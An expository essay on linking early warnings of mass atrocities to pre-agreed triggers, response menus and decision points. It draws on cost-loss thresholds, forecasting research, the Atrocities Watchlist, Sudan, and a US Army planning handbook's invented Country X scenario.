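# Linking early warnings to response options and decision points agreed in advance

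## Why a warning alone often produces no decision

Early warning is information and analysis about a possible harm, given in time for someone to act on it. Governments, the United Nations, regional bodies such as the African Union and some charities run early warning systems for civil war, genocide and other mass violence against civilians. In *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, Woocher (2008) described a process in which analysts scan many countries, judge where the risks are greatest, study the worst cases closely enough to sketch how violence might come about, and then present their findings to people who can act. Woocher thought the common picture of early warning, an alarm bell that rings just before disaster, was unhelpful.

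Timely and credible warnings often fail to lead to timely action. This failure is called the warning-response gap, a phrase Woocher credits to Alexander George and Jane Holl, who wrote about it in the 1990s. The term applies only when somebody saw the danger, said so in time and deserved belief, and the people in charge still did not act. If a government never saw an attack coming, that is an ordinary intelligence failure. Sometimes the people in charge decide not to act because they conclude that none of their options would help. It is more troubling when the question never reaches them in a form that requires a decision.

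One proposed remedy is to make part of the decision beforehand. Its main elements are a trigger, an option menu and a decision point. A trigger is a threshold that, when crossed, obliges someone to take an action named in advance. An option menu is a prepared list of possible responses, ordered by cost, risk or force. A decision point is a moment, set by date or by trigger, when named officials must choose a response or record why they chose none.

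In an invented case, a country has armed party militias and an election due in March. In November, a foreign ministry could agree that confirmed militia roadblocks in two provinces will count as the trigger. Its response options might range from a private call to the president, through election observers and frozen bank accounts, to support for a regional peacekeeping force. Three named officials would have to meet within 48 hours of the trigger, and in any case two weeks before the vote. This plan settles who has to answer a warning and what they will have in front of them when they do, but it does not predict violence. Writers in the field use these terms differently, and Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little consensus even among US intelligence agencies on how to define warning.

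### The price of believing a warning

The best-known explanation for why warnings often produce no decision, George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), begins with a conflict over timing. Analysts want to warn as early as possible, because that leaves the most room to act. Leaders want to put off hard choices because early evidence is thin, they are already dealing with other crises, and some problems go away on their own.

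A leader who accepts a warning must immediately decide what to do about it. That means choosing among unattractive responses, spending money or political credit, and perhaps admitting that present policy is failing. Doubting the warning postpones all of this. The prospect of the decision therefore affects how leaders read the evidence, and they become less receptive to a warning when accepting it would demand a lot of them. If George and Holl are right about this, better forecasts will help less than one might hope, because a more accurate forecast does not make the choice that follows easier.

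Other pressures also discourage leaders from acting on warnings. A leader who acts on a false alarm faces public criticism and will be slower to act next time. Senior officials receive more warnings than they can read, let alone act on. They also fear a "slippery slope", in which a modest first step commits the government to larger ones, so they see even a small measure as a major commitment.

Woocher reached a similar conclusion from psychology, drawing on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people will often risk a large loss to avoid a smaller certain one. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a $10 million mission would remove a 10 percent chance of a crisis costing $500 million. The expected loss without the mission is 0.10 × $500 million, or $50 million, five times the cost of the mission. But the $10 million would certainly be spent, while the crisis might never come,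 and Woocher expected many policymakers to take the chance. He expected analysts, by contrast, to overestimate the risk, because people who spend their working days imagining coups in detail tend to find coups likely. He inferred all this mainly from general research on judgement, with little direct study of officials handling warnings, and he called his account far from definitive.

George and Holl's example is Korea in 1950. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from South Korea the year before, and in January Secretary of State Dean Acheson had described a Pacific defence line that excluded the country. Signs of an attack from the North did reach senior people. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* recounts that the CIA director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, raised alarms before the invasion, while General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief in Tokyo, Charles Willoughby, assured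 MacArthur that it would not happen. If officials in Washington had believed the alarms, they would have had to reconsider whether South Korea was worth a war, and nobody did. North Korea attacked on 25 June, and within a week President Truman had ordered American ground troops into the fighting. The government ended up making the decision under far worse conditions, when a clear signal beforehand that it would resist might have kept the North from attacking.

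A simpler reading is that Willoughby was wrong and people trusted him. That autumn his office also refused to believe reports of thousands of Chinese soldiers in North Korea, and he dismissed captured Chinese prisoners as a few experts or advisers. Some of the failure was plainly bad intelligence work, though we can't tell how much from one case. Still, the episode fits George and Holl's account rather well, because accepting those reports would have meant rethinking an advance already under way.

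### The Atrocities Watchlist

In 2008 the Genocide Prevention Task Force, a panel of former senior US officials and other public figures, examined how one warning product, the Atrocities Watchlist, fared inside the US government. Its findings appear in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Preventing Genocide*. The warning staff of the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US intelligence agencies, had issued the short classified document every quarter since 1999. The watchlist sorted countries by level of concern and briefly described what was happening in each and what might change. It reportedly went to offices in the State and Defense Departments, the aid agency USAID and the National Security Council.

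Several current and former officials told the panel that they could not recall seeing the Watchlist or even hearing of it. Those who knew it mostly thought it thorough and accurate, but said it rarely named a country that policymakers, or anyone who followed the news, did not already know to be in danger. The task force concluded that the list added only marginal value. It saw a bigger problem in the list's links to deeper analysis and to any process for generating action, which were "fragile at best". This evidence comes from conversations, some of them among the panel's own members, and the panel did not report how many people said what. Still, the pattern makes it unlikely that officials mainly lacked a good list. The task force judged that it was already relatively easy to identify the one to two dozen countries at highest risk.

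The same chapter gives reasons why a decent list might be ignored. Earlier warnings carry less confidence, so a busy reader can dismiss them as alarmist. People whose job is to warn have an incentive to warn too much, since nobody will then blame them for missing something, and their readers learn to discount what they send. Some officials would rather not know, or would rather their superiors did not, because a minister who never received a warning is easier to defend than one who read it and chose to do nothing.

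That last observation goes beyond George and Holl's account of the reluctant leader, because here the staff keep the warning from the leader as a kind of protection. A rule requiring a record of who received a warning and what they decided would remove that protection. One former official told the panel that a warning was worth little without "an empowered process" of policy review and action, so the task force proposed that a serious warning should automatically trigger a policy review.

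### Three strengths of link

A government that wants to tie warnings to responses in advance can tie them loosely or tightly.

- **Review.** A warning obliges officials to meet, look at the evidence and discuss what they might do. They remain free to do nothing.
- **Choice from a menu.** Officials must pick one of the responses that their staff prepared earlier, or write down why they picked none.
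- **Fixed action.** Someone carries out a step agreed beforehand, with no fresh decision. Humanitarian agencies come close to this when they release aid on a forecast. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* traces the practice to disaster warnings that did not reliably lead to timely action, and describes its core as early actions that agencies have both agreed and financed in advance.

A duty to review, a menu of responses and fixed action address different parts of the problem. A duty to review is aimed at delay and at decision-makers who find it convenient not to know. A menu makes the decision easier because staff have already found and ranked the responses during a quiet period (George and Holl drew up a list of their own). It may also ease the fear that a first step will lead to deeper involvement, by showing where one could stop. Fixed action moves the hard choice to a time before the crisis.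 This makes it the most exposed to false alarms, since no one reviews the forecast before the money is spent.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 2007 for laws and institutions that would "compel appropriate action" once information about a genocide became known. Woocher thought this was politically out of reach. He also objected that responses have to fit the particular actors and dynamics of each crisis, and that a rule flexible enough to allow this would no longer compel action. This second objection would hold even in a friendlier political climate. It is a serious objection to fixing actions in advance to prevent atrocities, because a sanction that restrains one militia leader may harden another. It is much weaker against looser links between warning and response. A government can require a meeting or a written decision without dictating what is decided. It could probably also commit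 in advance to a few small steps that do little harm if the warning proves false, such as sending more analysts.

### Missing will or poor process

How much linking warnings to agreed responses can achieve depends on why officials fail to respond, and writers on the subject disagree about that. Stanton, in *Looking Backward into The Future*, attributes the failure to prevent genocide to a lack of political will. Hehir (2015) likewise argues that prevention depends on the will of states, above all the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The political scientist Mark Whitlock has tried to measure this often vague notion. In an interview, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *The role of political will in state responses to mass atrocity* (2024), he describes grading will on four levels, from token to interventionist, and grading what states actually did on a separate five-level scale.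 Using separate scales helps avoid the circular reasoning of inferring a lack of will from a lack of action and then using it to explain that inaction. Whitlock compared US responses to atrocities in Libya and Syria and found that will explained much of the difference, and that early warning and the capacity to respond could not explain it by themselves.

Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that this literature puts too much emphasis on political will and takes the warning itself for granted, even though scattered worrying signs do not yet amount to a warning. In a later book, Meyer, De Franco and Otto reframe the gap between warning and response as a problem of persuasion, and ask under what conditions a warning gets policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and mobilise.

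Links agreed in advance mainly address problems of process, since no rule about meetings will make a president willing to risk soldiers' lives. But the two explanations, weak process and lack of political will, overlap. If leaders resist warnings partly because deciding is difficult, as George and Holl argue, then preparation that makes deciding easier should reduce some of what looks from outside like a lack of will.

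The fall of El Fasher, a besieged city in Sudan's Darfur region, has elements of both. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, took the city in October 2025 and killed at least six thousand people in six days, by the UN human rights office's count. UN investigators have since found that the atrocities bear the markers of genocide, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). "Warnings abounded. It made no difference," Gavin (2026) wrote in *Failure to Act in Sudan (Again)*.

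Nathaniel Raymond, who directs a Yale laboratory that tracks atrocities by satellite, told a British parliamentary committee that his team had privately briefed UK officials more than two dozen times since July 2023. Raymond (2026) writes in *Written Testimony* that, at the first briefing, British diplomats at the UN asked him what could prevent a massacre. He proposed moving peacekeepers from South Sudan within four months, before the dry season opened the roads, but admitted that the Security Council was unlikely to agree.

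British officials later had a menu as well. ICAI's *UK aid to Sudan*, a review by the country's aid watchdog, describes an internal paper of 2024 with four options for protecting civilians:

- an international protection mechanism;
- protection work led by local groups;
- support for accountability and for engagement with the armed actors;
- more protection through humanitarian aid.

The Foreign Office chose the last option, which ICAI calls the least ambitious. Officials told the reviewers that they saw the value of locally led protection, but that an overstretched country team could not take on a complex new area of work. Ministers point out in the UK government's *Initial government update on UK aid to Sudan review* that Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting civilians which every other Security Council member supported, and that Britain has led on eight Council resolutions since the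 war began.

Requiring officials to choose from a menu of options would have changed little here, since they already had options and chose one. No British procedure could have removed a Russian veto either. But if someone had reserved staff and money for the more demanding options when drawing them up, the overstretched team would have been a weaker reason to refuse them.

*Warning Without Response*, a paper on the state of the field in 2025 by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that even robust early warning systems still rarely lead to timely political action. It counts more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier, at a time when aid budgets are shrinking. It attributes the lack of action to limited political will and institutional inertia, but also to ambiguous mandates, agencies that work in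 isolation and "unclear triggers for response". Some places also lack the people and equipment to respond quickly. The paper's recommendations include clear thresholds for action, protocols shared between agencies, and flexible, multi-year funding for prevention.

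## Setting warning levels and the thresholds between them

With only one warning level, a government has trouble choosing when to issue a warning, because early evidence is too weak to justify major measures, and modest ones may no longer work by the time the evidence is strong. George and Holl proposed a "calibrated warning-response system" to address this problem. Readiness rises in steps with the urgency of the warning, so officials can respond to a weak warning with modest measures and keep major ones for a strong warning. The Genocide Prevention Task Force later suggested three tiers.

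A warning level can stand for how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or how soon it might come, and designers have to say which they mean. Britain's weather service, the Met Office, combines likelihood with severity. Economou, Stephenson and colleagues (2016), in *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings*, describe its four colours, from green ("no severe weather") through yellow and amber to red ("take action"). A low chance of high-impact weather gets an amber warning, one level above the yellow given to a high chance of low-impact weather. Warnings of political violence probably need to combine likelihood and severity too. A near-certain clash that might kill twenty people may call for less preparation than a one-in-ten chance of genocide, but levels based on probability alone would rank the clash higher.

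### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters have a simple rule that a response is worthwhile when the probability of the harm (*p*), multiplied by the loss the response would avert (*L*), exceeds the cost of responding (*C*). The probability must therefore be greater than *C*/*L*.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Responding to an alarm costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, or $60 in total. The three sheep they could lose are worth $200 each, or $600 in total. Dividing 60 by 600 gives 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent, even though as many as nine in ten of his alarms may then be false.

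*L* is the loss averted, which is usually smaller than the whole loss. If a massacre would do 1,000 units of harm and a mission would on average prevent a fifth of it, *L* is 200.

When there are several possible responses, the same rule gives several thresholds. Suppose, for illustration, that a government can choose one of three responses to a threatened massacre. An envoy costs 1 unit and would avert 50 units of harm, an observer mission costs 20 and would avert 200, and a peacekeeping force costs 200 and would avert 500. The table gives the expected gain from each, *p* × *L* − *C*.

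| Probability of massacre | Envoy | Observers | Peacekeepers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.5 | −18 | −195 | None |
| 5% | 1.5 | −10 | −175 | Envoy |
| 30% | 14 | 40 | −50 | Observers |
| 50% | 24 | 80 | 50 | Observers |
| 70% | 34 | 120 | 150 | Peacekeepers |

The envoy is worth sending above 2 percent (1/50). Observers would be better than no response above 10 percent, but they have to be compared with the envoy, who would already be doing some good at that point. They cost 19 units more than the envoy and avert 150 more, so they are the better choice above 19/150, or about 13 percent. Peacekeepers cost 180 more than observers and avert 300 more, so they are the better choice only above 60 percent. At 50 percent a peacekeeping force is still better than nothing, and a government that had prepared no other response ought to send it.

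This is why a weak warning can justify a small step. At 5 percent, a warning is strong enough to justify sending an envoy but not peacekeepers, so a minister who thinks only of peacekeepers may conclude that it was useless. Economou and colleagues make the general point that a good warning rule is worth more when people have more actions to choose from.

Nobody knows these quantities for atrocities nearly as precisely as in the example. Economou and colleagues call the table of losses the hardest and most important part of designing a warning system, and they think an agency that can't state its losses for outsiders to criticise is in a weak position. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd describe the use of cost-loss analysis to decide which forecasts should release humanitarian aid, and planners who use it this way have the same difficulty. *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*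 argues that planners need to know whether a threshold remains suitable across all the possible costs and losses of the action in question.

Errors in estimating how well a response works matter little at the low end of the scale and much more at the high end. If the envoy is half as effective as hoped, the first threshold moves from 2 to 4 percent, which hardly changes when anyone would send one. But if peacekeepers would avert 400 units instead of 500, they beat observers only above 90 percent.

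### Rare events make long lists

New mass killings are rare, which limits how high a probability any worldwide forecast can justify. Suppose 160 countries have 1.5 new mass killings a year in total, and a list of the 30 riskiest countries catches two thirds of them. The list then contains one true case and 29 false alarms a year, and the other half a case a year falls among the 130 unlisted countries. A listed country has a risk of about 3 percent, nearly nine times that of an unlisted one, so the list is informative. But under the invented prices above, sending envoys to all 30 countries would cost 30 units and avert 50, while sending observers to all 30 would cost 600 and avert 200.

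Even a very accurate model can give more false alarms than correct warnings when wars are rare. In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, Ulfelder (2011) imagined 150 countries with five new civil wars a year. A model that correctly classified 80 percent of both the wars and the peaceful countries, about the state of the art at the time, would flag 33 countries, of which four would go to war. At 95 percent, a level Ulfelder did not expect to see in his lifetime, the model would still flag 12 countries to catch the five. Raising the warning threshold would shorten the list, but more wars would be missed.

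The published record looks much like the invented case. The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks countries every year by their risk of a new mass killing, which it defines as the killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a group. In its *2014 Statistical Risk Assessment*, staff were confident that nearly all new state-led mass killings would occur in the top 30 countries. Ten years later, its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) put the share at about two in three, this time also counting killings by rebels and militias. Staff got that figure by building the model on earlier years and testing it against later ones, not by checking how the published lists fared.

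The project counts one or two new mass killings a year among 168 countries. If its list of 30 countries includes two thirds of them, roughly one listed country will have a new mass killing in a single year, and about two will over the two years that each edition covers. In the 2024 edition, only Chad, Sudan, Burma and Pakistan had a two-year risk above 10 percent. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that India ranked fourth in the December 2025 edition, with 7.5 percent. At most three countries could therefore have reached the 13 percent at which observers become a better choice than an envoy in the example.

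A worldwide ranking can therefore support only the lowest warning level. Woocher (2011) reached much the same view in *Is a Public Early Warning System Necessary?*, writing that even the best global assessment does little more than sort countries into bands of risk. He wanted to use a watch list to direct closer monitoring of particular armed groups, their interests and their capabilities, and to base actual warnings on what that monitoring found. The response to a country's being listed is mostly more analysis, which takes few enough resources to be justified even with 29 false alarms. The list still has to be short. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), who assessed a set of genocide forecasts for 2011–15, saw great potential benefits if forecasters could make the list small enough for monitoring and prevention to be practical.

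### Death counts and the need for a line

The project's definition uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths. In an essay in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), Håvard Hegre, a conflict researcher at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), says he thinks such fixed thresholds are arbitrary. For wars involving a state in 2020, a threshold of 1,000 deaths a year barely includes the fighting in Ethiopia's Tigray province and in northern Nigeria, and it excludes Mali and Burkina Faso. A threshold of 500 includes those two but still excludes Cameroon. A threshold of 25 adds many places that were fairly quiet, such as Algeria.

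The threshold also discards information. If one model forecasts 200 deaths in a country and another forecasts 900, a yes-or-no test at 1,000 gives the same result for both. In forecasts of new violence, a rule that counts any year above 1,000 deaths as an onset if the previous year was below that number puts Mali and Burkina Faso "at risk of onset" in the same sense as peaceful Ghana.

Hegre wants forecasters to estimate the number of deaths in each of the coming months, with probabilities, whether the violence is new or continuing. In one of his examples, the toll has a 95 percent chance of passing 100, a 50 percent chance of passing 500 and a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000. When he wrote, his own forecasting system, VIEWS, used a yes-or-no threshold of 25 deaths a month. It has since switched to estimating the number of battle deaths. Hegre, quoted by PRIO, calls these estimates "best-estimate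 scenarios, not certainties".

Officials, unlike forecasters, need to know when they must act. They cannot tell from a curve of expected deaths whether they must cancel a trip to attend a meeting, and anyone who would rather not attend can always interpret the curve to justify staying away. With a clear threshold, everybody knows whether the duty to meet has begun, and an auditor can check afterwards. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, accept that forecasts should generally be probabilities, but still see a use for categories where people need simple communication or a trigger for clear action.

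The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as Hegre points out, users can apply any threshold they like to his forecasts. A ministry could decide, for example, that its Africa director must call a meeting when the forecast gives at least a 30 percent chance of more than 500 deaths in any of the next three months. The forecaster would still estimate deaths, and the ministry would set the threshold. The exact cutoff would still be somewhat arbitrary, but that matters little if crossing it leads to an afternoon meeting, and much more if it commits troops.

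### Statistical models and expert judgement

Ulfelder prefers to estimate the probabilities with statistical models, since Philip Tetlock's research found experts unreliable at anticipating international politics, and even simple models usually do better. A model's estimates are also harder to influence for political reasons. Woocher notes that publicly naming a country as at risk of genocide is politically charged, and that an institution's other interests can corrupt the analysis. If one analyst's judgement alone sets the warning level, ambassadors who want to avoid a dispute with the host government may press that analyst to change it.

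But the models are slow. The Early Warning Project's ranking of December 2024 used data up to the end of 2023, so it missed the violence against protesters in Bangladesh in 2024 and the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria. It also leaves out dangerous speech because there is no suitable data. A ranking like this can help put a country on a watch list in December, but can't be used to detect militia roadblocks the following March. Clionadh Raleigh, writing in the same collection as Hegre, doubts global models altogether because she thinks they impose a consistency across countries that does not exist. She would study each environment separately.

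The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* draws on a four-year forecasting experiment and concludes that pushing experts to state a probability adds useful information. This suggests that a model could set the lowest warning level once a year, while a panel of country specialists, each giving a probability, could set the higher levels as events unfold.

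The Met Office has a broadly similar system, in which a computer tool proposes a warning level and forecasters decide. Economou and colleagues tested the tool on rainfall in Devon and found that it issued fewer high-level warnings than a rule they had built from a typical user's losses. They concluded that it might not suit risk-averse users. Nobody had derived the tool's thresholds from an explicit statement of the losses from a miss or a false alarm, so the seemingly objective scheme contained an unstated judgement about risk.

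### False alarms and trust

Low thresholds produce false alarms even when they are set correctly. In the worked example, a government that sends an envoy at 5 percent will do so needlessly 19 times in 20, even though sending one is the right decision every time. The people who receive the warnings may still see the needless trips as mistakes. If they become slower to respond, as George and Holl expected of leaders, the best threshold changes.

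Roulston and Smith extended the cost-loss rule by assuming that fewer people obey warnings when forecasters set a lower threshold. In their simplest version, precautions cost almost nothing, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who obey equals the threshold. With a threshold of 10 percent, warnings precede 99 percent of harmful events, but only one person in ten takes precautions, so about 10 percent of potential losses are avoided. With a threshold of 58 percent, warnings precede only two thirds of the events, but 58 percent of people take precautions, so about 38 percent of losses are avoided, the most this version allows. The 58 percent threshold is close to the 60 percent that the Met Office was then using for early warnings of severe weather, whereas the plain cost-loss rule would have put the threshold near zero.

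The apparent case for warning only when fairly sure is much weaker for rare harms. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold cut average costs by less than 5 percent, because users who wait for near-certainty seldom get it. Mass killing seems to be a harm of this kind. Roulston and Smith also admitted that the link between false alarms and compliance, on which their result depends, is poorly understood.

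Studies disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter wrote that earlier research had found little evidence of an effect, but their own comparison of parts of the United States found more deaths and injuries where false-alarm ratios were higher. An experiment at the University of Washington, reported by PreventionWeb, also found that false alarms made people less willing to take precautions. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) says that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting early action, though openness from agencies can help preserve trust. However, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), research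 generally shows no loss of response, provided people understand the basis of the warning well.

Nearly all of this concerns householders and natural hazards. Officials who get the same briefing every quarter should be easier to keep informed about what a 5 percent warning means, but they also risk their reputations when they act. The humanitarian paper on valuing forecasts argues that the consequences of acting in vain are significant and that planners must count them. In the worked example, suppose every needless observer mission also loses 10 units of credibility, while a needless envoy, whom hardly anyone notices, loses none. Sending observers is then better than sending the envoy only when the probability is above 18 percent, up from 13, and the threshold for sending the envoy stays at 2 percent. Worry about lost trust is therefore a reason to set higher thresholds for visible responses,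 but it has little bearing on quiet ones.

Accuracy targets can also do damage. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology describe the bureau's yearly targets for fire-weather warnings, which are to catch at least 70 percent of events and keep false alarms to no more than 40 percent of warnings. A forecaster who is well above the first target late in the year but failing the second does best by warning only when a fire-weather event is almost certain. A list of 30 countries with one true case has a false-alarm ratio of 97 percent, so a target like this would rule it out. Taggart and colleagues would instead decide in advance how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and use that ratio to set the threshold. If a miss is 49 times as bad, forecasters should warn when the probability is above 2 percent, the same threshold as the envoy's.

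### Lowering a level

Writers on atrocity warning seem to have given much less thought to lowering a warning level than to raising one. The Early Warning Project lowers levels in two ways. It treats the 30 top-ranked countries as high risk, so a country leaves that group when 30 others rank above it. Its staff also decide each year which mass killings have ended, as the project's *About the Statistical Risk Assessment* explains. A cut-off by rank is awkward because a country can leave the high-risk group when others get worse, even if its own risk has not changed.

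A probability cut-off avoids that but can make the warning level switch back and forth. The Early Warning Project put Pakistan above 10 percent in the 2024 edition of its report. The next edition, *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, ranked Pakistan sixth, two places behind India and so at 7.5 percent or less. A government with a trigger at 10 percent would have raised its warning level for Pakistan one winter and lowered it the next. If monthly forecasts move between 12 and 14 percent, a government with a trigger at 13 percent could end up sending observers out and calling them home several times a year.

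Engineers usually keep a level from switching back and forth by setting the threshold for lowering it below the one for raising it, and by adding a delay. A ministry might raise the level at 13 percent, say, and lower it only after three months below 8. Some countries will then stay on a high level longer than the evidence warrants, which ties up staff and makes the level less meaningful. Officials also have a reason to leave levels high, because they would have to explain lowering one a month before a massacre but never have to explain leaving one in place. Letting a level lapse after six months unless analysts renew it in writing would counter this, because somebody would then have to defend keeping it.

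The forecast risk may also fall because the response is working. If observers arrive and the killing stops, the estimated risk will drop, and officials following a simple rule would then withdraw the observers. Before lowering the warning level, officials would need to estimate what the risk would be after the mission left.

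## Drawing up response options and attaching them to a warning

Officials can judge from a warning level how worried to be, but they also need to know what they could do. If nobody has worked out the options beforehand, their staff have to do it during the crisis, when time is short and some of the gentler responses no longer help.

George and Holl listed eleven uses for a warning, and several make sense even when the evidence is weak. Officials can collect more information, review what they have promised a threatened country, or rehearse the decision they would face if the warning came true. These steps take little more than staff time, so a false alarm wastes almost nothing. Other uses, such as reinforcing an ally to deter an attack, cost money or commit the government publicly, so the cost-loss rule requires a higher probability to justify them.

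George and Holl also urged planners to match responses to foreseeable cues before events occur. A cue can be much more specific than a warning level. In a country with a history of militia violence, planners might expect serious trouble if the army handed out rifles in one province or the government expelled foreign aid workers from it. They can agree beforehand what they would do in either case. An official who later reads about the rifles will have a proposal to accept or reject.

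In a decision rehearsal, the people who would have to make a decision work through it as though the warning had already come true. In the spring of 1950, for example, President Truman's advisers could have imagined North Korean tanks crossing the border and asked whether the United States would fight, instead of facing that question only after the invasion.

A rehearsal avoids some of the reluctance George and Holl described, because people can discuss an attack without first accepting that it is likely. It also doesn't commit anyone to act, and people may be bolder in an exercise than they would be with soldiers' lives at stake.

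### The US Army institute's handbook

*Mass Atrocity Prevention and Response Options (MAPRO)* (2012), a handbook from the US Army Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute, sets out a full procedure for preparing responses to mass violence. The institute called it an informal White Paper that was neither authoritative nor official US policy, so it shows how some experienced planners thought the work should be done rather than what the US government does. It reprints a 2011 directive in which President Obama complained that by the time atrocities come to senior officials' attention, "the menu of options has shrunk considerably".

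The handbook is for a planning team drawn from several government departments, and has six steps:

- **Step 0, monitoring.** Embassies and agencies look out for signs of atrocities during their ordinary work.
- **Step 1, starting to plan.** Someone with enough authority decides that the risk justifies planning, and gives a team its task, its lead office and its deadline.
- **Step 2, analysis.** The team studies the possible perpetrators, the victims and the outsiders who might help either, and lists American programmes in the country that it could expand, change or threaten to cut.
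- **Step 3, policy.** Senior officials choose among a few broad policies and set a goal.
- **Step 4, the plan.** The team divides the work into phases, gives each agency its tasks, and talks the whole plan through in an exercise.
- **Step 5, execution.** Agencies carry out the plan and adjust it as the situation changes.

The warning enters at step 1, where a new edition of the Atrocities Watchlist, an embassy report or a charity's alarm can each prompt planning. The institute set no threshold at which planning must start, so an official who would rather not open the subject can leave the procedure unused. The institute did point out that a thorough assessment of a country's conflicts can take up to a year, which is a good reason to begin early. It thought 20 to 30 pages reasonable for many cases.

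The handbook's tools are diplomatic (such as mediation and travel bans), informational (such as human rights monitoring), military and economic. The institute also sorted them into three approaches by their risk and how far they intrude on the other country's sovereignty. *Suasion* means persuading leaders through inducements and pressure, mostly by diplomacy. *Compellence* means punishing, isolating or intimidating them, for example by freezing their bank accounts or sailing warships near their coast. *Intervention* means committing troops and other resources to prevent or stop the killing, with or without the government's consent.

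This scale indicates fairly well how forceful a response is, but it is a poor guide to price or speed. Breaking off diplomatic relations counts as compellence but costs almost no money, while humanitarian aid counts as economic support for intervention and can be expensive. A menu that officials can use in a hurry needs to list separately what each option costs, how long it takes and whether they could undo it.

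### A menu for Country X

The Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute illustrated its procedure with an invented West African state, Country X. A failed rebellion in the country's West Calen province between 1998 and 2003 led to 300,000 deaths. The Calens remain poor and increasingly want to secede and join their kin in neighbouring Country Y. The Noot-dominated government has begun encouraging armed groups from the nomadic Chim tribe to attack the Calens. In the past month raiders have killed, raped and looted in several Calen villages, sometimes with the army's help, and thousands of people have fled.

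In the scenario, planners offer their supervisors two policies. The first is low-key support for the UN and regional organisations. The second adds larger American programmes in Country X, more direct diplomacy, and planning with allies for possible military intervention. The supervisors choose the first, but tell the planners to keep a policy statement ready for the second. A week later, inflammatory speeches by government officials in Country X set off attacks on minority leaders. A committee of senior officials from across the US government meets, hears updated briefings, and adopts a strengthened version of the second policy. The committee can move quickly because staff have already done most of the writing.

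The handbook divides prevention into routine engagement, targeted prevention and crisis management, which can serve as three warning levels. The menu below assigns some of the handbook's tools to these levels. The costs and lead times are rough, illustrative figures, except for the year given for a thorough assessment, which comes from the institute.

| Warning level | Option | Cost | Lead time | Can officials undo it? |
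|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Atrocities possible | Raise West Calen at meetings already in the diary | Almost none | Days | Yes |
| | Write a conflict assessment | Staff time | Weeks, or up to a year for a thorough one | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Risk rising | Send extra specialists to the embassy | Low | Weeks | Yes |
| | Negotiate the use of bases in neighbouring countries | Little money, some political credit | Two months | Mostly |
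| | Train a West African peacekeeping force | Moderate | Two months | No, but the force can serve elsewhere |
| 3. Atrocities imminent | Recall the ambassador | Loss of access | A day | Yes |
| | Freeze leaders' foreign assets | Low for the US government | Days to order, longer to hurt | Yes, by returning the money |
| | Put military units on alert | Moderate | Days | Yes |
| | Fly in and supply the West African force | High | One month if bases and training are ready, otherwise five | Hard once civilians depend on it |

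The last row shows why lead times matter. Suppose the level 3 warning comes six weeks before mass killing begins. If negotiators have already secured the bases and trainers have finished their work, the force arrives about two weeks before the killing starts. If these preparations begin only at level 3, the force arrives three and a half months after the killing starts. A slow option therefore needs two entries on the menu, one for preparing it and one for using it, with the preparation at a lower warning level. Most level 2 warnings will not be followed by mass killing, but preparing can still be worthwhile if it costs little compared with sending the force.

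Reversible options suit the lower levels, where false alarms are most common. The institute pointed out that an ambassador's return can serve as a reward for better behaviour, and that preparing units to deploy signals resolve "without making an irrevocable commitment". But the government of Country X may also recognise that the preparations are reversible and conclude that the troops will probably not deploy.

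A menu should also have a row for doing nothing. The handbook attributes the bias towards inaction partly to government procedures that emphasize the costs and risks of acting, and it recommends that planners set out the risks of inaction as well. For Country X, these would include a larger refugee crisis in Country Y and a more expensive intervention later.

### Skipping the lower steps

*Preventive Diplomacy*, a chapter of the Genocide Prevention Task Force's 2008 report, warns against escalating one step at a time, which a menu arranged by warning level can seem to require. Governments often need to show that they tried peaceful measures first, or they may not win international support for harsher ones. But leaders planning a massacre can exploit a predictable sequence, conceding just enough at each stage to delay the next. The task force thought stronger measures taken earlier often had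 a better chance of success. It advised against tightening sanctions gradually, since minor and symbolic ones are unlikely to deter a regime bent on killing.

The army institute also saw no requirement to exhaust weak measures before trying strong ones. It feared that raising pressure slowly would give perpetrators a long time to kill. Neither group tested this systematically, but the reasoning is sound where killing could spread within days.

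It is compatible with warning levels as long as the levels determine which options must be ready and officials remain free to decide which to use. If the army suddenly attacked West Calen while Country X was still at level 1, officials should go straight to the level 3 options, although some would be unavailable because nobody had prepared them. Early action also has an advantage because, as the institute observed, inducements tend to work less well once a crisis has erupted.

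### Do visible options make leaders willing to act?

The Genocide Prevention Task Force also argued that the United States is more likely to respond when leaders can see a range of workable options. It said the belief that only full-scale military intervention would help has "fatally undermined political will" in the past. If this is right, a menu of options saves time and also creates some of the political will that other writers treat as fixed.

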